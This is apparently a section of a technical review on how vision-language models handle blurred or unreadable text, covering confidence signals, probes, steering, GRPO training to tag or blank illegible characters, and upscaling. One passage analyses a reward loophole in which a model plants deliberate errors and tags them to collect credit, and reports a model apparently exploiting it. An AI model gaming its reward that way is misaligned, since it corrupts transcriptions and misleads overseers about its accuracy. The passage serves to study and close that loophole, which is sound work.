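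Many VLMs now write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning ends with "so the last digits are 4817", the model is almost certain to repeat those digits in its answer, whether or not the image supports them, so their high probability doesn't show that it could read them. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this explanation by masking every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recalculating the answer's probability. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, from 0 for a random order to 1 for a perfect one. For Qwen3-VL-8B, masking the answer raised the score from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 it had without reasoning. Masking random words raised it only to 0.21.

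Welch and colleagues recommend agreement between sampled answers instead, because it held up or improved on most of their tests. Prompting the model to reason raised the score for agreement from 0.35 to 0.68 on maths questions, but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.26 on photos of pet breeds. Reading a tiny code is probably more like recognising a breed, since reasoning can't add detail to the image.

The damage depends on the model. Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, asked four models 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a photo. Singal then measured entropy, the spread of the token probabilities, in the answer and in the reasoning. This table shows how well each separated right from wrong among the "yes" answers:

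| Model | AUROC, answer | AUROC, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no reasoning | 0.90 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, reasoning | 0.72 | 0.76 |

(The fourth model, InternVL3, reasoned on only half the questions, and the two signals were about equally good when it did.)

Reasoning made the answer's probabilities useless for detecting wrong answers from Qwen, but not from GLM. Longer reasoning in Qwen was itself a sign of a wrong answer, with an AUROC of 0.71, perhaps because the model wrote more about difficult images. These figures are rough because each model gave only 34 to 51 wrong "yes" answers.

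Singal also reports that treating unclear replies and those with the longest reasoning as refusals raised the Qwen reasoning model's accuracy from 71% to 94%. Most of that gain came from no longer counting 221 unclear replies as wrong, which alone brought accuracy to 91%. Neither study tested models on reading small text.

### Probes on internal activations

Yao and colleagues did test text. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma3-12B, using four sets of questions:

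- OCRBench v2: 10,000 questions about text in scenes and documents
- SEED-Bench-2-Plus: about 2,300 questions about charts, maps and web pages
- HierText: 1,612 questions about signs and documents, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and checked by people
- EgoTextVQA: questions about text in driving videos, limited to clips under a minute

One type of probe used the model's activations at each layer, averaged over the answer's tokens. The other used the attention from those tokens to parts of the input. Some probes combined all the layers, and one version used only attention to visual tokens. The most successful design trained a separate small network on each layer's activations, then took a majority vote of the five networks that did best on validation data.

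The training target, y, was the answer's score under the dataset's own marking scheme, from 0 to 1. Training adjusted the probe's output, s, to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −[y × log s + (1 − y) × log(1 − s)]

Each dataset supplied 60% of its questions for training, 20% for validation and 20% for the final test. The researchers compared the probes with eight baselines by abstention accuracy, the share of cases in which a method accepts a right answer or withholds a wrong one. The table gives averages over the four datasets:

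| Method | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes, vote of five layers | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Probe on attention to visual tokens | 0.721 | 0.737 (no videos) |
| VLM trained to judge answers | 0.722 | 0.667 |
| Agreement between five answers | 0.646 | 0.714 |
| Token probability | 0.669 | 0.660 |
| Stated confidence | 0.604 | 0.455 |
| Instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.427 | 0.504 |

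The other three baselines scored at most 0.63. One trained the model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to its answers, and two applied fixed formulas to attention or activations.

The paper reports a 7.6% gain over the best baselines, but these averages suggest a smaller one. The activation probes beat the best baseline by 2.8 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma. The comparison is also uneven, because the published scores imply different error rates for the same model. On SEED-Bench-2-Plus, Qwen's answers were wrong about 42% of the time in the probe results and 50% in the token-probability results.

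For scale, withholding every answer would have scored about 0.54 for Qwen. The probes' practical effect is easier to see on OCRBench v2, where the scores imply these results for every 1,000 of Qwen's answers:

| | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | 442 | 558 | 0 |
| Activation probes | 321 | 90 | 121 |

The probes blocked most of the wrong answers but also withheld more than a quarter of the right ones.

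Probes trained on HierText also responded to problems they hadn't been trained on, including white boxes over the text, added noise and questions about text that wasn't there. Their average abstention accuracy on these tests was 0.825. However, these changes make more answers wrong, so a probe that triggered abstention too often could also score well.

Abstention accuracy was much lower when Yao and colleagues trained the activation probes on one dataset and tested them on the others, averaging about 0.61. Agreement between answers, which needs only a threshold, averaged about 0.68. Varied training data helped, and attention probes trained on OCRBench v2, the broadest set, also reached 0.675. A company with thousands of checked invoices could train a useful probe for similar invoices, but would have to test it again before using it on screenshots.

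The signal was usually strongest in the middle of the network, around layers 15 to 20 in Qwen and 20 to 30 in Gemma, and weaker near the output, but on OCRBench v2 it stayed strong through most of the later layers. Yao and colleagues suggest that the final stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions, degrade the signal near the output.

### Steering a model towards abstention

To make a refusal more likely, *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's activations before it answers, whereas a probe evaluates an answer the model has already given. The approach resembles the steering of GUI agents in the previous section, but it uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

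To find the relevant features, the researchers gave the open model LLaVA 1.6 a set of 25,000 multiple-choice questions about photos, 20,000 of them altered to have no valid answer. They compared cases in which the model correctly chose "Unanswerable" with cases in which it correctly answered. They kept the three features most associated with abstaining and the three most associated with answering. While the model processes a new question, the software applies this change:

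new activations = old activations + gate × strength × (abstaining directions − answering directions)

The gate runs from 0 to 1 and opens further when the abstaining features are already active, which limits the effect on answerable questions.

On UNK-VQA, a test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions about photos, the results were:

| Method | Answerable: right | Unanswerable: refused |
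|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 30.4% | 48.5% |
| Steering | 31.5% | 50.3% |

Steering added 17 correct refusals per 100 unanswerable questions and lost 6 right answers per 100 answerable ones. Needless refusals probably account for most of that loss, although the paper doesn't separate them from new wrong answers. Stronger steering raised correct refusals to 54.4% and lowered right answers to 29.5%. The instruction to abstain made the model refuse nearly everything. Asking the model to check its answer and applying a threshold to the probability of "True" did almost as well as steering.

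Most of these unanswerable questions asked about something that didn't match the picture, and none were unanswerable because of blur or small print. On another benchmark, steering worked well for mismatches but poorly when the question fitted the picture and only the correct option was missing. It handled 30% of those cases, against 41% for a threshold on token probabilities. An unreadable invoice number may be closer to the missing-option case, since an invoice clearly has a number and a plausible answer is easy to produce.

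### Choosing a threshold

Most of these methods need a threshold below which the software withholds an answer. Singal's results for the Qwen model without reasoning show what a stricter one costs. The model answered all 1,000 questions, and the software then withheld the 20% or 37% of answers with the highest entropy. The last three columns give 1 point for each right answer and deduct 1, 3 or 9 for each wrong one:

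| Answers withheld | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 874 | 126 | 0 | **748** | 496 | −260 |
| 200 | 753 | 47 | 121 | 706 | **612** | 330 |
| 370 | 609 | 21 | 265 | 588 | 546 | **420** |

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, it is best to accept every answer, but at a penalty of 9 the strictest threshold is best. Each stricter threshold also loses more right answers for each wrong one it blocks. The first 200 refusals block 79 wrong answers and lose 121 right ones, or about 1.5 right answers for each wrong one. The next 170 refusals lose 5.5 right answers for each wrong one.

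In the table, a withheld answer is worth nothing. In practice, a clerk can look at the paper or the software can send a larger crop, which reduces the downside of a strict threshold. A model can also learn to mark only the doubtful characters, so the rest of the answer remains usable.

Developers should set the threshold using images as poor as the ones they expect. Ferdous used clean photos to fit a correction to Qwen's confidence. The correction reduced calibration error in most conditions but raised it from 0.65 to 0.76 in severe low light.

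## Training models to mark what they cannot read

Training can teach a model to mark characters it can't read, whereas a threshold can only withhold an answer the model has already written. A trained model could transcribe an invoice number as INV-2026-0, followed by a sign that four digits are illegible. To encourage this, developers need a training target other than ordinary accuracy, which gives an invented ending at least as much credit as a marked gap.

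He et al. trained a model to leave out characters that a person couldn't recognise. Guan et al. trained one to transcribe everything and put tags around the parts it probably got wrong. Both teams used the same training method.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts instead of copying sample answers. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each one. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. A penalty keeps the model from changing too much from its starting point. *LightOnOCR* (2026) describes a small OCR model trained this way, with 28 transcriptions of each page scored by automatic checks.

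For answer number i with score r, the adjustment depends on its advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the correct response to the clerk's photo is INV-2026-0 followed by four blanks, and the score is the share of the 14 characters that match. Writing each blank as an underscore, a group of four answers might look like this:

| Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
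| INV-2026-04817 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| INV-2026-03962 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| INV-2026-0\_\_\_\_ | 1.00 | +1.61 |
| INV-\_\_\_\_\_\_\_\_\_\_ | 0.57 | −1.15 |

The last answer omits six legible characters and has the lowest score. A suitable scoring rule can therefore discourage needless blanks as well as invented text.

The method works only if the model sometimes produces the desired behaviour by chance. If all four answers had invented an ending that matched none of the blanks, all would have scored 0.71, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. Both teams therefore began with a "cold start", a round of ordinary fine-tuning on sample answers that contain the blanks or tags.

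### Leaving out illegible characters

KIE-HVQA, the set of damaged documents that He and colleagues built, has 2,000 training examples and 400 test questions. The researchers located the individual characters of each answer and blurred or covered some of them. Every character then belongs to one of the three classes from the first section, and each class has its own rule:

| Class | In the damaged word "Beautiful" | What the model should do |
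|---|---|---|
| Legible | B, a, u, f, u, l | Copy it |
| Partly hidden, but a person could recognise it | e | Note the damage, but still copy it |
| Unrecognisable | t, i | Put a space in its place |

The reward compares the model's output with the correct output in three ways, once for the clear characters, once for the unclear ones and once for the final answer:

reward = c₁ × unclear + c₂ × clear + c₃ × final

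Each part is a similarity from 0 to 1, and the c's are weights:

similarity = 1 − edits needed / length of the longer text

If each hidden letter becomes one space, a model that correctly restores the whole word "Beautiful" gets only 0.78 for its final answer, because two of the nine characters need editing. The paper also gives a formula that multiplies the total by a factor based on character counts, but its pseudocode leaves that factor out.

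The cold start used pictures of single words in random fonts with varying damage. GPT-4o described the pictures in words, and DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, wrote out the reasoning that the new model would learn to imitate. The researchers applied this training and then GRPO to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The scores are average similarities, out of 100:

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
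|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| Trained 7B model, cold start only | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
| Trained 7B model, cold start and GRPO | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

The two commercial models are long out of date, so the comparison is now of historical interest. The gap may have reflected the benchmark's conventions more than the models' visual ability, since only the trained model had practised the required output. GPT-4o scored lower on clear characters than on unclear ones, which would be strange if the scores measured visual ability.

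The gain over the starting model is also uncertain because the paper's table gives identical scores for the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5-VL. One row is probably a copy of the other.

The cold start alone brought the average to 52.20, and GRPO added another 5.85 points, but the effect of GRPO depended on the reward. When He and colleagues rewarded only the clear characters, the score on unclear ones was 44.15, well below the 57.25 from the cold start alone. Teaching a model to leave gaps and then training it further on only legible text could therefore undo the earlier training.

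Misread characters, invented characters and needless gaps all lower the similarity score, so a score of 58.05 doesn't mean that the model avoided invention 58% of the time. The benchmark doesn't measure false abstention separately. Results on OCRBench, an ordinary reading test, are somewhat reassuring. The trained model scored 180, 179 and 183 in three categories, compared with 181, 181 and 182 before training, so it can't have started leaving out much undamaged text.

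A plain space is also a risky way to mark a gap. Many programs trim spaces from the end of a field, which would turn the clerk's result into INV-2026-0, a shorter invoice number with no sign that anything is missing. A visible marker for each missing character would survive trimming and preserve the number's length.

### Tagging doubtful text

Guan and colleagues let the model guess but require it to tag its guesses. With braces standing for the tags, the clerk would get INV-2026-0{4817}. A reader can see that the last four digits need checking, and still has the correct word if the model tags one that was right. The danger is that later software may strip the tags and keep the guess.

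The website Paper Notes has a machine-written summary of Guan and colleagues' paper, which is a weaker source than the paper itself but gives many details of the method. According to the summary, the researchers began with a cold start, for which they ran the untrained model on damaged pages, compared its output with the correct text and put tags around the errors. They then trained the model to reproduce this tagged output, mixing in correct transcriptions so that it wouldn't just learn to repeat its errors.

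The Blur-OCR benchmark uses text from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. According to the summary, the researchers added noise, blur and background textures to images of the text, covered patches of them, and reduced their resolution. The benchmark has 107,520 training images and 2,048 test images.

The main score is an F1 for the tags, which treats them as predictions of errors. Precision is the share of tagged words that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong words that have a tag. The trained model scored 0.685. The summary gives these results by word:

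| System | Tag F1 | Transcription accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.039 | 73.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.205 | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.163 | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, flagged by spread of token probabilities | 0.410 | 84.0% |
| Disagreement between five models | 0.491 | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to tag | 0.685 | 83.9% |

The training barely changed accuracy, and the tags identified errors better than either of the signals from the previous section. Recall was 62%, which together with the F1 score implies a precision of about 77%. In a typical 100 words, about 16 would be wrong. The model would tag 10 of these and miss 6, and it would also tag 3 correct words. A reader who checked the 13 tagged words could correct most of the errors, but about 7% of the untagged words would still be wrong. The false alarms are roughly 4% of the correct words, and each takes a moment to check.

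Developers can also train a model to report better confidence scores. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, 2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while a reward that included calibration improved it. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, 2026) took a similar approach with VLMs, weighting each token in training by how certain the visual evidence was. This improved calibration on thirteen benchmarks, along with visual reasoning accuracy. With only one score for a whole answer, though, the clerk still can't tell which digits to check.

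### Stopping a model from planting errors

A reward for tagging errors creates an obvious loophole. A model could misspell an easy word on purpose, tag it and collect the credit. The summary of Guan and colleagues' paper gives this formula for the reward, which can't go below zero:

reward = (1 − e) + λ × η × e × F

Here e is the transcription's error rate, and F measures how well the tags match the errors, weighting precision more than recall. The researchers set λ to 0.9, and the factor η is normally 1.

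If the tags are perfect, F is 1 and the reward is 1 − 0.1e, so every error lowers the reward slightly, even when it is tagged. If λ were 1, the reward for perfect tagging would be 1 no matter how many errors there were.

Take a page of 100 words, 10 of which the model can't read and gets wrong:

| What the model does | Wrong words | F | Reward, λ = 0.9 | Reward, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags nothing | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
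| Tags every word | 10 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Tags exactly the 10 errors | 10 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adds 10 deliberate errors and tags all 20 | 20 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Gets everything wrong and tags everything | 100 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

With λ at 1, a page of tagged nonsense scores as high as an honest transcription. When the researchers tried this setting, the model apparently exploited the loophole. Its tag F1 rose to 0.811, but its accuracy fell to 76.7%.

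Lowering λ to 0.9 doesn't close the loophole completely. The summary's claim that an extra error always lowers the reward, even with a perfect tag, is true only of the highest reward available. Suppose the model on this page tags nothing and gets a reward of 0.90. If it then deliberately gets one easy word wrong and tags it, it has 11 errors, one of them tagged. F rises from 0 to 0.33, and the reward rises to 0.92. Tagging one of its real errors instead would raise the reward slightly more, to 0.93, but the model would have to identify that error first, while a deliberate error is easy to find.

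The incentive to plant errors and tag them fades as the tagging improves. At the trained model's 77% precision and 62% recall, planting one more tagged error on the page would lower the reward by about 0.0006. That penalty is tiny, so the safest evidence that the model wasn't planting errors is that its accuracy hardly changed.

The factor η discourages a model from skipping text to earn tagging credit. The scoring rules treat text missing next to a tag as if the tag had covered it, so a model could skip a difficult paragraph and leave a tag at the edge. If the lengths of the output and the correct text differ by a factor of more than 1.3, η drops to 0.5 and halves the credit for tagging. Without this rule, accuracy fell to 78.2% as the model shortened its output.

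The cold start was just as important. Without it, the tag F1 was 0.009, because the model almost never produced a tag for GRPO to reinforce. A cold start with randomly placed tags, which taught the model the format but not where the tags belonged, raised the F1 to about 0.3.

### Models that notice missing evidence and answer anyway

Both teams taught their models a new form of output, but the probes in the previous section suggest that a model may already have some of the necessary knowledge before this training. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested this with 1,852 questions about ordinary, unedited photos. Half the questions couldn't be answered because the photo didn't show the relevant detail well enough. A language model wrote the questions, and the researchers removed those whose wording gave away whether they could be answered.

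Eight open models and three commercial ones received 300 of the questions, each in two prompts. One prompt contained only the question, and the other asked the model to judge whether the question had an answer.

| Models | Prompt | Unanswerable: recognised | Answerable: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Just the question | 11.4% | 0% |
| Open | Judge it | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Commercial | Just the question | 16.3% | 2.0% |
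| Commercial | Judge it | 94.9% | 31.6% |

The models evidently could detect many of the bad questions, but they rarely did anything about them unless asked. He and Chen call this a disconnect between representation and action. But the last column shows that a model asked to look for problems also finds them where there are none, so part of the improvement comes from a greater readiness to say no.

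Evidence from inside the model avoids that problem. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the researchers found a direction in the activations that separated answerable from unanswerable questions when the model was judging them. The same direction separated them almost as well when the model was simply answering, with an AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.92.

He and Chen think that training rewards answers so heavily that this signal doesn't reach the output. Making the activations during answering more like those during judging barely helped, raising the share of correct decisions from 76.7% to 77.3% in a model already trained to make them. Their method, Rep2Act, instead trains the decision itself. The model has to write a code for "answerable" or "unanswerable" before anything else, and the rest of its reply follows from that choice. Training uses two additional rules:

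- The model must give the right code a clearly higher score than the wrong one.
- The reasoning and answer must be more probable after the right code than after the wrong one, so that the model doesn't choose "unanswerable" and then answer anyway.

When the trained model chooses, the software averages the code's probability in the model's ordinary output with an estimate from a small classifier run on the model's activations.

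Rep2Act raised the share of correct decisions from 56.7% to 86.3% for the 3B model and from 59.3% to 88.7% for the 7B model. The paper reports that this didn't cause excessive refusals. But the published precision and recall imply that the 3B model declined about 14% of the questions it could have answered, whereas the open models had previously declined none. The 3B model's score on TextVQA, a standard test of reading text in photos, fell by only 0.3 points, so the needless refusals seem to be concentrated on questions that are barely answerable.

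The internal signal may also be less general than it looks. On two other sets of unanswerable questions, Rep2Act's AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.57, close to random, and the 3B model chose correctly between answering and abstaining only 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 51% to 53% without the training. The model seems mainly to have learned to recognise the missing evidence in He and Chen's own questions, though they consider this effective generalisation.

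A model can also refuse correctly but give the wrong reason. One rival method began the reply with a fixed statement that the question was unanswerable and left the model to supply the reason. It made the right decision 81% of the time, but only 26% of its replies were fully correct. The clerk needs the right reason to know whether to get a new photo because the last four digits are blurred or email the supplier because the document has no invoice number.

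### Adding the missing cases to the training data

The signal may fail to reach the output because the model was never trained to express it. Ahmed and colleagues made that argument about images that are blank or don't match the question. Their remedy, support completion, adds those images to the training data. ("Support" is the mathematical term for the range of inputs that a distribution covers.) Each question appears four times, with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The correct response to the last three is to decline.

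The researchers repeated the second stage of training on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different selections of examples. The first three columns of results show how often the model gave an unsupported answer.

| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, different kind | Right image, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Right images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
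| Right and blank images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Right images, with some unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

Training only on questions paired with the right image made the model answer almost everything. A company might well fine-tune a model this way, using its own archive of clear invoices. Adding blank images to the training fixed the problem only for blank images. Training the model to refuse in general left most of the problem in place.

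Wrong images of the same kind were the hardest case. Over four full training runs, unsupported answers fell from 74% to 0.4% for blank images, but only from 38% to 24% for wrong images of the same kind. In text recognition, the closest equivalent is the right invoice with unreadable digits, because the document looks as expected and only the detail is missing.

In the same four runs, the share of right images the model declined rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%. One run with another model, InternVL3-8B, cut unsupported answers from 71% to 3%, but the model then declined 44% of the right images, and its accuracy on them fell from 53% to 36%. In another run that differed only in the random starting point of the training, the model declined only 6%.

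Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often images are bad. If 1 upload in 100 were blank or wrong and the averages for Qwen applied, the training would prevent about 36 unsupported answers and cause about 1,200 needless refusals per 10,000 uploads. If half were blank or wrong, it would prevent about 1,800 unsupported answers and cause about 600 needless refusals.

After training, developers can make the model refuse less often by lowering the score of the token that begins a refusal. In one run, this reduced needless refusals from 29% to 10% but raised unsupported answers from 6% to 10%. For this model, a separate program that checks whether the image fits the question caught bad images about as well as training did. The trained model still gave more right answers on valid images (45% against 38%), because the separate program can only discard answers, not improve them.

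The rates come from an AI judge. When the researchers compared it with human reviewers, they found that it labeled too many answers unsupported, so the true rates before and after training are probably lower.

### From synthetic blur to real damage

He et al. and Guan et al. both used software to damage their images, so they knew exactly what each page had said. But a model may learn to recognise the marks the software leaves. He and Chen found an example of this risk in an earlier benchmark, which blanked out table cells to make questions unanswerable. A small classifier could identify the altered images more than 99% of the time without seeing the question. A model trained on them could do very well by looking for empty cells, without getting better at noticing a faded receipt.

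Testing a model on one kind of image damage is also a poor guide to how it handles another. In Singh's tests on Hindi, noise left DeepSeek-OCR's character error rate at 3.4%, slightly better than on clean images. Low resolution raised it to 52% and blur to 112%, largely because of the repetition loops described earlier.

There is some evidence that models can apply what they learn to new cases. Ahmed and colleagues didn't train their models to decline blurred images, but when they blurred valid images, the share that one model declined rose from 22% to 75%. Declining is only correct, though, if the blur has removed the answer. They also tested leaving one of ten subject areas out of the training at a time. The rate of unsupported answers in the missing area averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% when training covered all ten. Learning to decline therefore carried over well to new subjects, though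 the images were still blank or wrong in the same ways as those in training.

He and Chen's method did much worse on new datasets, so a model trained on Blur-OCR may not tag the right words on 1970s microfilm. Real damage differs from synthetic damage in ways that could matter. A fold or coffee stain affects neighbouring letters together, ink bleeds through from the back of the page, and an old typewriter may print the same letter badly every time. A convincing test would use real pages on which people had already marked the unreadable words. It would count inventions, tagged errors and needless tags separately for names and numbers.

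### Who decides what is legible?

In setting their training targets, He and colleagues count a character as legible if a person could recognise it, while Guan and colleagues count it as legible if the model reads it correctly.

The human standard in KIE-HVQA relies partly on models' judgments. For part of the dataset, the researchers cut each damaged character out of the image and asked several VLMs, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whether it was visible. A person reading the whole word might well have recognised some characters that the models judged not visible in isolation.

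A more basic objection is that models differ in what they can read. *Beyond OCR Accuracy* (2026) compared systems that answer questions about blurred text. Fine-tuning one of them on damaged images raised its score from 28.0% to 57.5% at the same level of blur. Labels based on what the original model could read would teach the fine-tuned one to leave out text it can read. Labels based on what a person with sharp eyesight can read would in effect train a weak model to guess at characters it can't make out.

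Judging by the model's own errors avoids both problems, because the reward changes as the model improves. But it counts a correct guess as a successful reading. If the model correctly fills in the hidden "ti" of "Beautiful", training doesn't reward it for tagging the word. That suits someone who wants a readable transcript, but not a historian who needs to know which letters are still legible on the paper. The standard works better for identifiers, because guesses at four hidden digits are almost always wrong, so the model soon learns to tag them.

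The rule gives an odd result when a model rewrites legible text. If the model returns "problem" for a clearly printed "prbolem", the rule calls for a tag around the word. A tag is better than nothing, but the model should have copied the word as printed, as the human standard requires.

In their study of charts, Oamen and colleagues avoided borderline cases by fading each chosen piece of text towards grey and then blurring it so heavily that neither people nor models could be expected to read it. People then checked whether the rest of the chart revealed the answer. Labels made this way are reliable, but a model can't learn from them to tell characters that are hard to read from those that are impossible to read.

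Automatic labels can be worse than either standard. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a model for reading text in poor video frames. In training, each frame's label is the single automatic transcript of its video. If a sign is clear in one frame and unreadable in the next, the second frame's label still contains the sign's text, and the paper acknowledges that this "would reward guessing". People checked the labels only for the validation and test sets.

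The same thing can happen with still images if someone transcribes a full-size scan and the model receives a smaller copy. Even a transcription that a person had carefully checked would then teach the model to invent digits.

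## Getting a better view: zooming, tiling and reading the underlying text

A model that marks four digits as unreadable has behaved correctly, but the clerk still needs the invoice number. Whether zooming in helps depends on when the digits became unreadable. If the invoice is sharp on a 4K monitor and the service shrank the screenshot, the digits are still in the original file, and a crop of that file will show them to the model. In the clerk's badly lit photo, the digits were already blurred when the camera saved the picture. Cropping can't recover them, so the clerk needs a new photo or another copy of the invoice.

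### Cropping, enlarging and AI upscaling

A crop helps because the service has less to shrink. When an agent sends the whole 4K screenshot, the button label's 10-pixel capitals shrink to 6.7 pixels before they reach Claude. A crop of 800 by 200 pixels around the label arrives at full size, so the capitals stay at 10 pixels. The crop also uses 29 × 8 = 232 visual tokens instead of 4,784.

Enlarging the copy that the service has already shrunk is different. Shi and colleagues apply a standard result from information theory:

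I(text; enlarged image) ≤ I(text; image before enlarging)

Ordinary enlargement adds no information about the text, because it calculates every new pixel from the existing ones. If a blurred 3 and a blurred 8 produce the same pixels, they also produce the same enlarged pixels. Enlarging can still help a model use the detail that is there, because each letter then covers more tokens. That may be why doubling the size of screenshots reduced wrong refusals in Kwak and colleagues' tests of GUI agents.

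AI upscalers produce sharper pictures because they have learned what sharp pictures usually look like, but the inequality applies to them too. When the pixels don't determine a digit, the upscaler may still draw a crisp one.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TGSR*, measured this on 847 real photos for which they also had a sharper version. They enlarged the poor version in several ways, ran a text-reading program on the results and compared its output with the correct text. Their precision and recall figures imply these results for every 100 pieces of text in the photos:

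| Method | Read correctly | Wrong or invented |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (bicubic) enlargement | 22 | 10 |
| Swin2SR | 31 | 17 |
| PiSA-SR | 41 | 34 |
| SUPIR | 37 | 45 |
| TeReDiff | 42 | 37 |
| TeReDiff with TGSR | 42 | 17 |

PiSA-SR, SUPIR and TeReDiff are diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. They made much more text readable than ordinary enlargement did, but they also more than tripled the number of wrong readings. Results were worst for small text. In the smallest quarter of the text, only 15% of what the program read from TeReDiff's images was correct.

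Hu and colleagues also report that 77% of the text regions in one large set of upscaled images were "hallucinated". That figure overstates how often text was invented, because their labels also include regions where the checking model found nothing readable, and they had heavily damaged the images beforehand.

Their remedy, TGSR, is a form of abstention that leaves illegible text blurred. While the upscaler runs, a detector looks for text that the upscaler is probably inventing, and the software pulls those regions back towards a plainer enlargement. This raised precision from 53% to 71% and barely changed recall, although 29% of the readings were still wrong.

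Other upscaling papers describe similar errors. *TextSR* (2025) shows StableSR and SUPIR producing incorrect characters, and *Enhanced Generative Structure Prior for Chinese Text Image Super-resolution* (2025) describes distorted or extra strokes in badly degraded text. *DetailScale-SR* (2026) avoids the problem by having someone supply the text as a prompt. That works for restoring a poster whose wording is known, but it doesn't help the clerk find out what an invoice says.

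An upscaler that draws the wrong digit puts the error in the image, as the Xerox scanners did, so developers should not use generative upscalers in any system that reads identifiers.

### Tiles and two-step zoom

An agent that doesn't know where the detail is can cut the whole image into tiles or ask the model where to look. Vohra and Xu compared these methods on their 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photos:

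- **Whole photo:** the original file at the service's default setting.
- **Highest setting:** the whole photo at Gemini's ultra high level. The other services had no higher setting to try.
- **Tiles:** a small overview of the photo, followed by 4 or 9 tiles from the original. Neighbouring tiles overlap by a tenth. The 9-tile version uses only 4 tiles if the photo is less than 4,000 pixels long.
- **Two-step zoom:** the model sees the photo and names the region it needs. A second request contains an overview and a crop of that region from the original, with a 20% margin on each side.

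The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly:

| Model | Whole photo | 4 tiles | Up to 9 tiles | Two-step zoom | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 72.2 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 78.5 | 80.5 | 83.0 | 71.7 |
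| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 67.1 | 65.7 | 70.2 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 82.2 | – |

Splitting the image into up to nine tiles added 11 to 15 percentage points for Claude and Gemini, while Gemini's highest setting added only 4 to 6. The two-step zoom did about as well as tiling and used roughly 40% as many image tokens, counting both requests. Its small lead over tiling on Gemini could be due to chance.

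OpenAI's gains look much larger, but its default setting rejected 215 of the 601 photos, and each rejection counted as a wrong answer. Without tiles, Sol got 79.0% of the 386 accepted photos right. If it had done equally well on the rejected ones, tiles would have added 4.7 points instead of 33.

Tiling also helps when a photo hasn't been shrunk. On the 304 photos that Claude received at full size, it still added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Vohra and Xu think this is because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole photo. Having less to search in each tile may also help.

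The two-step zoom works only if the model returns a usable region. Flash-Lite returned a valid box for 87% of the questions, and for the rest the second request sent the whole photo again. A valid box can also miss the object. For a long document, tiles are safer if the agent can't tell whether the box covers the right area.

### Deciding when to zoom

Always sending tiles wastes tokens on photos that the model can already see clearly without them. Before calling the model, Vohra and Xu tried to predict which photos needed tiles. Their program used the image's size, the service's limits and the smallest size the model could read in the eye exam to calculate whether a detail 16 pixels high would stay readable. If so, it sent the photo whole.

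The check failed on Claude and Gemini because at least 96% of the photos passed it and were sent whole. The eye exam had suggested that the models could read print about 14 pixels high or smaller even in an 8K photo, so a 16-pixel detail seemed large enough to read. The program scored 11 to 14 points lower than splitting each photo into up to nine tiles.

The check wrongly treated the readable size as large enough for any detail, even though a model still gets half of the clean, clearly marked codes wrong at that size. In the one set of questions that records where each object is, the typical target was 36 pixels across, yet tiles raised Claude's and Gemini's accuracy by 8 to 18 points. Lowering the check's assumed size to 8 pixels recovered about half the benefit of tiles for Claude and Flash-Lite, and a quarter for Flash. A size check may work better for printed numbers, which are closer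 to what the exam measured, but the developer should still require print well above the readable size.

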